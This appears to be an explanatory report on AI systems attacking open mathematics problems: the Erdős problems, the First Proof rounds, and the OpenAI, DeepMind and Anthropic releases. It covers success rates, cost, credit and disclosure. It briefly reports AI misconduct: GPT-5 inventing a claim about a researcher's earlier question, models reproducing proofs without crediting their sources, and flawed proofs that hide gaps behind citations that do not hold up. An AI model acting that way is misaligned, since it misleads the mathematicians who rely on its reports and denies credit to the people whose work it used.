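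The searches were good. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Problem #1043 is whether a certain flat region, defined by a polynomial, always has a direction in which its shadow is at most 2 units long. Christian Pommerenke answered it in 1961 in a brief remark between two theorems, and the review of his paper in the main mathematical database overlooked the remark, so a keyword search would have had little chance of finding it. Most of the work behind his answer was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

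In another case the model added a small step of its own. A question related to problem #750 is whether there are networks in which every piece with m points contains a large "independent set", meaning a group of points with no links between them. The paper that GPT-5 found shows instead that every such piece contains almost m points that split into two groups, with links only between the groups. GPT-5 made the easy deduction, which no search engine would have made, that the larger group is therefore an independent set of nearly m/2 points, as the question requires.

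### How many of DeepMind's 700 answers survived

At the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia generates a solution, checks it in ordinary mathematical language rather than in Lean, and revises it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers were left after each check, which few announcements do.

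| Check | Answers left |
|---|---|
| Problems that Aletheia received | 700 |
| Aletheia's own checker found the answer potentially correct | 212 |
| Mathematicians could definitely grade it right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct on some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct on the intended reading | 13 |
| New, as far as the team could tell | 4 |

The graders found 137 of the 200 answers fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 were valid proofs of something Erdős had not meant to ask, often something trivial. Aletheia had not received the definitions that Bloom's site uses, so it often used another legitimate meaning of a technical term. Such mismatches could occur even when the problem was transcribed perfectly. Aletheia correctly solved problem #75, which was non-trivial as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then explained that he had written it down wrongly.

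Only four of the 13 remaining answers seemed new. Aletheia had found explicit solutions to five of the problems in the literature, and had worked out solutions to another four for which people later found earlier solutions. Of the four that seemed new, two settled only part of a problem with several parts, and one followed immediately from published results. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four deserved a research paper of its own.

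Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest step was not checking the proofs, as they had expected, but finding out whether a problem had already been solved and whether the AI's solution addressed the right question. Their count of new solutions was once as high as nine. It fell as they and outside experts searched further, never because anyone found a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey from summer 2026, still gives an outdated count of five new solutions and eight old ones. Feng and colleagues call their own classification an upper bound on novelty, and readers should treat any new claim of a first solution the same way.

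Old solutions are hard to find partly because nobody thought they mattered. The answer to Erdős problem #1089 is an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering him. Aletheia, and later GPT-5.2 Pro and the proof system Aristotle, found a counterexample for #397 that is nearly the answer to a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. A very good secondary-school student could therefore have found it, but someone who had heard only that AI had solved a problem Erdős posed in 1980 would not have guessed this.

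People can overlook their own earlier work. Howlett reports that Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, contributed a supposedly unpublished problem to First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, but had forgotten that an archived copy of his website contained a partial proof.

### Rediscovery or recall

When a model produces a known proof, it may have worked the proof out again or absorbed it during training, which would make the proof weaker evidence of the model's ability. For the four rediscovered solutions, the DeepMind team read the logs and confirmed that Aletheia had not copied the published answer during its run. They could not rule out that it had absorbed the answer in training, perhaps indirectly, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

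Bubeck and colleagues include a case that looks very much like this. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how few checks are needed in a type of error-correcting code that has to avoid certain patterns in a network of n points. After several wrong arguments, and an invented claim that one of them had asked the question online before, the model gave an elegant proof that the code needs at least n/2 checks, rounded down. The two researchers then found a construction showing that this number is enough. They were delighted, but later learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, with exactly the proof GPT-5 had given them. When someone put the question to GPT-5 Pro afresh and asked what it knew about the problem, the model named Alon's paper.

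A simple precaution after getting a proof from a model is to open a new session and ask who has proved the result before. Doing this would have turned up Alon's paper. Bloom, Tao and others now post unsuccessful AI searches on the Erdős site as weak evidence that no solution has been published.

Rediscovery can also be evidence of ability. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that finds the minimum of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper proved that no step makes more progress than the one before as long as the step size is at most 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function can bend. He asked the model to improve on that, and in under 18 minutes it proved the same for step sizes up to 1.5/L. The model's result was not new, because the paper's second version had already reached 1.75/L, the best possible. But Bubeck confirmed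 that the model had not searched the web, and its proof was quite different from the one in the second version. Bubeck works for OpenAI and this is one example, though he says it was the first paper he tried.

### What AI has done on the Erdős problems since

For a few months after October, results were much as DeepMind's study would suggest. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Erdős problem #333, which he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone to search the literature more thoroughly. By January 4 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. The solution was still not very original. Barreto, who also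 co-wrote the DeepMind study, stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human work.

The results became much stronger in the seven months after OpenAI apologised over a literature search. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of problem #1196 and got a solution. It was significant enough for Tao and other established mathematicians to join the two friends in writing it up. In May, OpenAI's model applied algebraic number theory to the unit distance conjecture in a way that nobody had managed before. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, he would have recommended it "without any hesitation".

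Early in 2026, Bloom's site listed 483 problems as solved, and by the start of August it listed 565. The increase includes both human and AI work, and both new and rediscovered proofs, so it is a poor measure of what AI discovered. Individual cases are better evidence. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them.

### The ten results of August 2026

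On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten results from Astra, a model it had not yet made public. They covered several fields and included solutions to three Erdős problems. All ten came with Lean certificates, and OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000. Its announcement originally claimed that the problems had been open for ten years or more, with "no progress on the main result" in that time.

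Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that specialists objected within days. One of the ten results concerns how tightly balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Astra improved the upper bound, the density that no packing can exceed, but did not find the densest packing. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He called this deliberate and said it "points to research misconduct".

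Another result concerns groups, the algebraic objects that describe symmetry. A group is "sofic" if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra's proof shows that at least one is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned at first, but when he read the proof as he would read a human one, he found it less novel than it had looked. Its key step combines ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper.

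Most readers of OpenAI's original sentence would have wrongly concluded that nobody had made progress for ten years. The sentence was technically defensible, because it was about "the main result" and neither of those papers produced a non-sofic group. OpenAI changed the wording, and the current version of *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims only that each result resolves or makes substantial progress on "a long-standing open problem".

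The company also told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, met the standards people expect of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. But Miller and Fournier-Facio were complaining about credit, and a Lean certificate that a proof is correct doesn't show whether the paper credits the person who had the main idea.

The charge of deliberate misconduct is harder to support. Fournier-Facio thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas behind the non-sofic result in the paper, and he blames the publicity around it. A missing citation could also be unintentional if a model reproduced an argument without its source, as GPT-5 did with Alon's. That would not excuse the omission, since the company's staff prepared the manuscripts and could have asked an expert in each field to read them before publication.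 They also had some warning, because after the unit distance result in May, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood noted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the proof had not credited very similar ideas in the literature. Wood said this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew of those ideas.

### Does combining known ideas count?

An AI's use of known ideas is a weak reason to discount its result, because human proofs combine known ideas all the time. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that solutions to open problems often synthesise existing techniques, and that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Scientific American concluded that Astra's trick is superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces rather than an ability to make a profound intellectual leap. That may be right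 about how Astra works, but both of the earlier papers on sofic groups had been available since 2019, and no specialist had put them together. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called Astra's argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

The earlier papers do affect how far Astra advanced, which should be measured from 2019 rather than from when the question was first asked. The theorem is new, and its proof combines existing ingredients in a new way. Establishing this requires reading the proof alongside the papers it draws on, which only a handful of people can do for any given result. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones.

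AI solutions fall on a continuum, which Tao has described in terms of contamination. At one end, the solution is already in the literature and the model repeats it, as with the problem about codes. Towards the other end, the model applies or recombines known methods in ways that can amount to legitimate research. The non-sofic group result is well towards this second end. A critic who dismissed it as recombination would also have to dismiss much of what mathematicians publish.

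### Grading the AI's share

Soon after the Erdős study, the DeepMind team proposed a way to rate results. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives each result a letter for the AI's contribution and a number for the result's importance. H means people produced the core mathematics and the AI's part was minor. C means people and the AI each contributed something essential. A means the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention, although people may still have posed the question and written the paper.

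The team graded its own results from 0 to 4. Level 0 is for something that would suit an olympiad or a student exercise, level 1 is for a minor new result, and level 2 is for work that a respectable journal would publish. Level 3 is for papers in the top five general mathematics journals, and level 4 is for landmarks such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

| Result | What people and the AI did | Grade |
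|---|---|---|
| Erdős #652, #654 and #1040 | Aletheia solved them, two only in part | A0 |
| Erdős #1051 | Aletheia solved it | A1 |
| Formulas for "eigenweights", constants from arithmetic geometry | People asked for three families in turn, and Aletheia derived each one | A2 |
| Inequalities for models of gas molecules on a network | The AI supplied the strategy and key lemmas, and people worked out the proof | C2 |
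| Speed limits for a decision-making algorithm | People had a proof, and Aletheia improved one ingredient | H2 |

For the inequalities, Aletheia supplied the plan and the mathematicians Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo worked out the details, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. In places they kept only the AI's statements and found their own proofs. The headlines "AI proves inequality" and "mathematicians prove inequality with AI help" would therefore both be misleading.

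A result can get an A even after a lot of human selection. The eigenweight paper grew out of a lucky success during wider testing, in which the system made no autonomous progress on most of the research problems. Level 2 ranges from very minor papers to highly influential ones, so Feng and colleagues warn the public not to read A2 as a sign that AI has caught up with human mathematicians. The letter can also be debatable. If an AI's remark leads a mathematician to the key idea, the result gets an H, even if the research would never have happened without that remark.

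Prompting raises a similar difficulty. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so Barreto learned to phrase the prompt to make the problem seem easier than it was. This takes skill, and the model might have failed without it. But the phrasing adds no mathematics, so the solution could still earn an A under these definitions.

In February 2026 the team knew of no autonomous result that came close to level 3. Gowers's verdict three months later would put the unit distance paper at level 3, since the *Annals* is one of the five journals. If OpenAI's account of how the model found the proof is complete, its grade would be A3.

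Developers who grade their own systems have a reason to overstate the AI's contribution, and Feng and colleagues say mathematicians now do too, because it brings them publicity. The team therefore proposes a "human-AI interaction card", a short record of who contributed what, in order, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the research paper that grew out of #1051 shows why a single label is not enough. Aletheia solved the original problem, about when an infinite sum is irrational. People extended the result from products of two neighbouring terms to longer products, and asked for a more interesting generalisation. Gemini Deep Think suggested one, with a rough argument that was not a proof. People then weakened the assumptions, proved the final theorem and found examples showing that it could not be improved. The team grades the first solution A1 and the finished paper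 C2.

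## How many problems were tried and how often the system succeeds

A mathematician has good reason to try an AI system on her own problem if it found ten correct, original proofs in twelve attempts, but very little reason if it needed twelve thousand. OpenAI released "a selection of ten results" in August 2026 without publishing the full set of problems attempted, as Willison (2026) noticed the same day.

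### The October 2026 release

OpenAI said in October that it had given its internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The 722 papers cover 372 of those problems, so the model got some result on about 9.3% of them. Dividing the 722 papers by 4,000 would give 18%, which overstates the success rate because there are nearly two papers for each problem covered.

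The 4,000 is a round number, but the exact figure hardly affects the rate, which would be 10.6% if the true figure were 3,500 and 8.3% if it were 4,500. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew affect it even less. The rate depends more on what counts as a result. The table uses OpenAI's own classification, which Leech and colleagues report as percentages of the 372.

| What counts as success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
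|---|---|---|
| Any result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |

The relevant rate for someone who wants to know whether the model will settle a question is 5.9%. But a partial result can matter far more than a full solution to a lesser problem. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function in a certain vertical strip, one unit wide, lie on the strip's centre line, at 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In October OpenAI's model proved that none lies beyond 7/8. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edge. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result". The 9.3% rate gives it the same weight as a special case of a minor problem.

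Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI says that the theorem on the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed much more computing. The 9.3% is therefore close to a success rate for one modest attempt per problem, but it includes at least one exception.

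Some of the 372 successes also depend on each other. The model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. This proof relies on two other new theorems from the same release, so an error in either would remove more than one success from the count.

Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21%, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples rather than general proofs.

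Leech and colleagues call the October rate insanely impressive, but point out that it is lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They calculate the October rate on about 4,000 major open problems, but don't say which problems the 45% is based on. Readers can't tell from the two figures whether the model got better or worse, because the problem sets may differ in difficulty. A model that solves 60% of easier problems and 5% of harder ones would score 45% on a set in which nearly three-quarters of the problems are easier, but about 9% on a set in which only 8% are. Giving the model less computing time per problem would also lower its score.

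### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Many systems get several attempts at a task, so their success rate can be measured in at least two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> and pass^k is p<sup>k</sup>.

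| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in ten (pass@10) | Ten successes in ten (pass^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | about 6 in a million |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 35% |
| 0.99 | almost 100% | 90% |

Pass@k is the right measure for discovery as long as answers are easy to check. If Lean can reject the bad proofs, nine failed attempts waste only some computing time. Without Lean, someone who receives ten proofs from a system with p = 0.3 has to read a little over three on average to find a correct one, and each wrong one may take her days.

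For work that nobody checks, pass^k is the better guide. If an agent files ten expense claims every night and gets each one right 90% of the time, at least one claim will be wrong on about two nights out of three. To file the whole batch without a mistake on nine nights out of ten, the agent would need to get about 99% of claims right.

Real attempts are rarely independent, mostly because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a system always solves three problems in a set of ten and never solves the other seven. Putting its average success rate of 30% into the formulas gives a pass@10 of 97% and a pass^10 of almost zero. But with ten attempts at every problem, the system would still solve only the same three, so both measures are 30%. An evaluator can avoid this error by running each problem several times, calculating pass@k and pass^k for each problem, and then averaging the results.

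Attempts at the same problem can also fail for the same reason. Ten copies of a model have the same training, so if one misstates a theorem, others probably will too. Dependence between attempts sometimes helps, as when a person tells the model to retry an approach that looked promising in an earlier attempt.

### First Proof

OpenAI chose which problems to give its model, ran it, and decided when and how to publish. In First Proof, a project that a group of mathematicians started in 2026, developers make none of these choices, at least in the later rounds. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, set out ten questions from its authors' own research. They had proved the answers but never published them, and they posted those answers online in encrypted form. The encryption kept the proofs out of reach of search engines, and posting them in advance prevented the organisers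 from changing an answer after seeing the entries. The test covers only the last stage of research, proving a statement that somebody has already formulated.

The February round was an informal trial in which anyone could try the problems for a week and nobody formally graded the entries. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, language models in the organisers' own trials confidently presented proofs for all ten problems, and two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. The rules forbade mathematical help from people, but several outside entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues with a model. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos gave "One prompt isn't enough" as their first lesson and reported that AI had solved two problems for them, subject to checking.

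OpenAI entered with a model it was still training. Its chief scientist at first thought that six of the model's ten proofs were probably correct. Six days later, the company no longer counted one of those six and put the number at five or more, with several proofs still under review. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company got the proofs. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification and style, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI also kept training the model during this work. The model solved two of the problems early on, a third later in its training, and a fourth two days after that.

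Five out of ten therefore resembles a pass@k score, not the success rate of any one system. The value of k is unknown, people did the checking, and later attempts drew on earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledged that its process was "not as clean as we would like". Measuring how much the supervision added would require a controlled test.

The second round, in June, was such a test. *Nature* called it the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) accepted only publicly available models, or harnesses that call such models, and ran everything themselves. Each system had 24 hours to return solutions to ten problems, with no further contact. Thirty specialists then graded the anonymous solutions. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed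 only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without a second review.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six or seven problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on four or five, because a few proofs were borderline. The organisers later settled on seven and five.

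These rates apply to problems that similar models had already failed to solve. Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several leading models, with half an hour for each, and none solved any of the ten that went into the benchmark. The organisers dropped two other candidates after these trials because the answers followed quickly from published work. A random sample of what mathematicians prove in an ordinary month would probably have been easier. The ten also varied greatly in how long they had taken people to solve. One contributor and his colleagues had found their answer, a counterexample, within a few hours, while two others had put in four or five months of serious effort.

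### The October round

The third round took place in the same month as OpenAI's big release, with ten new problems and a different scoring rule. Referees could give a wrong solution a negative score, while a blank submission scored zero. The penalty reflects the time that referees lose on bad proofs. On a scale from −1 to 1, if we assume for simplicity that every proof gets either the top or the bottom mark, a system that is right with probability q scores 2q − 1 points on average when it submits. It should therefore submit only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

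First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the systems and the models they used. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which tested another harness on the same problems, gives the official scores for all five systems. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

| System | Main models | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
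| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download | 0 |

Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined to answer five of the ten problems. It was right on three of the five it answered, which is 60% of its answers but 30% of all ten problems. A mathematician who has to read the output may care more about the 60%, while someone who needs the problems solved will look at the 30%.

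ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Ten problems is also a very small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from some large class, a score of seven would be compatible with a true success rate between about 35% and 93%, at 95% confidence. The gap between June and October could easily be luck. Comparing ProofCouncil with Astra in the same round is somewhat more reliable, since both attempted the same ten problems.

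### How reliable the agents were

The First Proof runs are useful evidence about how reliable agents are in general, because each system worked unattended for hours and the organisers published the logs. In June an application error left ProofCouncil with no solution to one problem. The developers of Momus, a harness from Princeton, found signs that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its calls to the underlying model. These faults had nothing to do with mathematical ability, but a user who leaves a system running overnight would still count them as failures.

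The harness can affect results as much as the model does. Three of the October systems used GPT-6 Astra, and they scored nine, seven and four. MerLean used the same model as OpenAI's entry, plus a second model and much extra code, but did worse than Astra with a plain prompt. A model's success rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for an agent built on it, or vice versa.

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the June referees also found that the systems' flawed proofs tended to work through the routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. These errors take a lot of work to find because most of the proof is correct.

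Different systems also made the same mistakes. On a computability problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that ran the same model gave similar solutions and left out the same earlier work by Dan Turetsky. On a geometry problem, none of the four systems made substantial progress. Running them all again would probably have helped much less than the pass@k formula suggests.

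### Counting from somebody else's list

Most AI work on open problems happens outside such tests, in several companies and among thousands of users, and no one has a record of all the attempts. An evaluator can instead take a list of open problems that an outsider drew up for other reasons and count how many AI systems have solved. This at least prevents a company from choosing the set of problems to suit its successes.

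Without a list of the problems tried, a tally of solved problems can't give a success rate. In early December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. That number is remarkable, but it doesn't show how many problems they tried.

Even a count from a fixed list doesn't give a success rate, because it combines the work of every laboratory and mathematician and leaves out an unknown number of failed attempts. Famous problems also attract more attempts than others. Nor does the count show who deserves credit for each solution. For example, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, resolved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 together with internal Claude models, and this counts as one resolved problem regardless of who had the ideas.

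Epoch AI, a research group, has a stricter rule for *open problems*, its benchmark of 50 problems. It credits AI with a solution only if the AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it relies heavily on what the people involved say. In one case it refused credit because an author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. Under this rule, the count will be lower than the number of problems AI helped to solve, perhaps much lower.

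The success rate also depends on which list of problems is used. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, which language models judge by comparing them in pairs. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI's October results include apparent proofs for 90 of these, or 18%, about twice the rate for all the problems attempted. These figures don't establish that the model does better on important problems, because the 18% is a share of the whole list, some of which OpenAI may not have attempted, and OpenAI may have worked harder on famous problems.

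ProofAtlas acknowledges other weaknesses. It has separately dated notes on the status of only 148 of the 500 problems, so it may have missed solutions to some of the rest, as happened on Bloom's site. It also sometimes ranks a problem and a substantial part of it as two entries, so one proof could count twice.

### Why 9% can be a large advance

A success rate is hard to interpret without the cost of the failures. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000 per successful attempt. If the failures cost about as much, the 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result and $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. The failures may well have cost more, since a model can stop once it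 finds a proof but may otherwise keep running.

Even the top of this range is small compared with a mathematician's salary for a year's work on a problem. But TechSpot reports that the Navier–Stokes proof alone took millions of dollars of computing.

Costs in First Proof are easier to compare because the organisers recorded them. According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts in October cost $36, or about $5 per correct solution. ProofCouncil's attempts cost $1,888, or about $210 per correct solution. It solved two more problems than Astra, each at an extra cost of more than $900. The same money would have paid for about 52 complete runs of Astra, some of which might have solved those two problems. But someone would then have had to pick the correct proofs out of 520. Part of ProofCouncil's cost is for doing that sorting automatically.

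GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten First Proof problems, while an even stronger model got results on only 9.3% of the 4,000 open problems. These rates are for quite different kinds of problems. Every First Proof problem has a proof of at most 12 pages, which its contributors had found before the test began. An open problem may need a 200-page proof or an idea that nobody has had yet. Some of the 4,000 may be impossible for any system to solve because the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle them.

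The rate is better compared with earlier attempts on the same problems. Specialists had left these 4,000 problems open, in many cases after years of trying. The model made progress on one in eleven of them, mostly from a single prompt, and no person or group had done that nearly as quickly. The low rate is tolerable as long as failed attempts use few resources and are easy to recognise. Lean makes failures easy to recognise where a formal proof exists, but for a written proof this depends on how often the model reports that it has no answer. A model that returned convincing but false proofs for the other 3,600 problems would be much less useful than one that reported having no answer, even though both would have a success rate of 9.3%.

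## How announcements are published and independently assessed

OpenAI did not have to reveal in October how many problems its model had attempted. Any expert can check a published proof, but only the company knows what its staff typed, how long the model ran, which attempts failed and why it picked those problems. To judge more than the proof, readers need the company to disclose these details, and it often has reasons to withhold them.

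### Why announcements leave things out

AI companies sell access to their models and raise money based on what the models can do, so they have an incentive to publish lists of solved problems but not lists of failures. Even the costs they do publish can be hard to interpret. In August, OpenAI wrote that the total number of tokens needed for its ten solutions "would cost roughly $2,000". Willison took this to mean up to $2,000 per problem, or up to $20,000 in total.

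Companies also have reason to hurry, since one that waits may lose priority to a competitor or to a mathematician who subscribes to an AI model. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes the company's February work as "a fast sprint" when explaining why the process fell short of a controlled evaluation. On September 21, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved "more than 100 long-standing open problems". The papers came out fifteen days later. Until then, someone halfway through a proof of a well-known conjecture had no good way to find out whether the model had already resolved it.

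Outsiders also could not run the model. They could still check a proof, but they could not measure how often the model succeeds or test whether a single prompt was enough.

### What the advisory group asked for

By September many mathematicians had lost patience, and nearly 8,000 endorsed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. TechSpot reports that more than two dozen Fields Medalists signed it. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They and the company agreed instead to form an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study. Its nine members include Tim Gowers, Martin Hairer, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. According to AGMAI, its members are not paid for this work and have no say in any company's decisions.

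In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) expected AI companies to spin whatever the group said. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain about poor releases. Jerome Buzzi replied under the post that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been interested.

AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies and published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on September 29. The recommendations say that a mathematician who fully understands a proof should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as with any other paper. The new rules are for proofs that nobody understands yet. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week after the recommendations and said it had drawn on the group's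 advice.

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| The model's name | Identified it only as the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof |
| The prompts | Published them for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | Published one for the same ten results |
| Time taken and estimated cost for each result | Announced an average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
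| Formal proofs where possible, with their status clearly stated | Published Lean code for many proofs and warned that some of the others could have issues |
| How it chose the problems | Gave no explanation in its announcement |
| How many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve | Gave the total attempted, about 4,000 |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and kept earlier versions public |
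| An end to testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Refused |

OpenAI therefore met some of the requests in part and turned down the last one. The total number of attempts was the most valuable disclosure, and an improvement on August. But the group had good reason to ask about failures of *comparable difficulty*. If most of the roughly 3,600 failures were on much harder problems than the successes, the model's chance of solving a problem of middling difficulty is better than 9%. To find out, readers would need a list of the failures, or at least a breakdown by difficulty.

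An average running time has a similar weakness. If 360 of the 372 results took one hour each and the other twelve took 63 hours each, the average would still be three hours. A mathematician who allowed three hours per problem would then allow three times as long as a typical problem needs, and far too little time for a hard one. The prompts cover fewer than 3% of the results, so readers mostly have to take OpenAI's word that a single prompt was enough.

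It was also not entirely clear what had been formally proved. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) attached a "Lean" badge to each family of papers that came with code. The badge helps readers, but Buzzard found that some of the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. AGMAI had asked for a challenge file with every formal proof, which would make such a gap much easier to see.

### Private testing and quick release

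AGMAI's objection to proprietary models is about fairness as well as checking. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its warning about a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". A specialist could spend two years on a problem and then see it solved first by a model she isn't allowed to use. OpenAI answered that it has to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists, and that it was working to release this one responsibly.

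OpenAI has a point, since a company should know what a model can do before deciding whether to release it. But it could learn a good deal by testing the model on solved problems like those of First Proof, without taking an open problem away from anyone. A model that solved all of those would need to be tested on harder ones, but it is difficult to see why that would take 4,000 open problems.

Companies have strong reasons to publish their results quickly. Nobody else can use an unpublished theorem, and other people may waste months proving it again. Publication also lets readers find mistakes. By October 10, four days after the release, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 papers that needed repairs, besides the three that OpenAI withdrew, and they consider this normal for mathematics at the frontier. AGMAI wants significant results out "as soon as possible". If a full formal proof would take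 unacceptably long, it would accept the paper without one, as long as the company says so.

AGMAI asked companies to use their own models to search the literature and to rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper before release, rather than leave this work to outsiders. On October 24, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help improve OpenAI's papers, which they said "can be difficult to understand" (*oai-math-revised*, 2026). OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences about AI-generated results, but AGMAI would prefer that existing non-profit institutions decide who gets such money.

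### Anthropic's lattice results

Releasing a result quickly is more complicated when it might help someone break encryption. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four lattice cryptography papers, the work of unreleased Claude models. It had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about lattices, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, seem to be very hard even for a quantum computer. Cryptographers use these problems to build "post-quantum" encryption, which is meant to resist the large quantum computers that could break much of today's encryption. The two main standards of this kind from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are ML-KEM, which helps two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital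 signatures. Both rely on structured lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes them efficient but gives an attacker more to exploit. Unstructured lattices are slower and may be safer.

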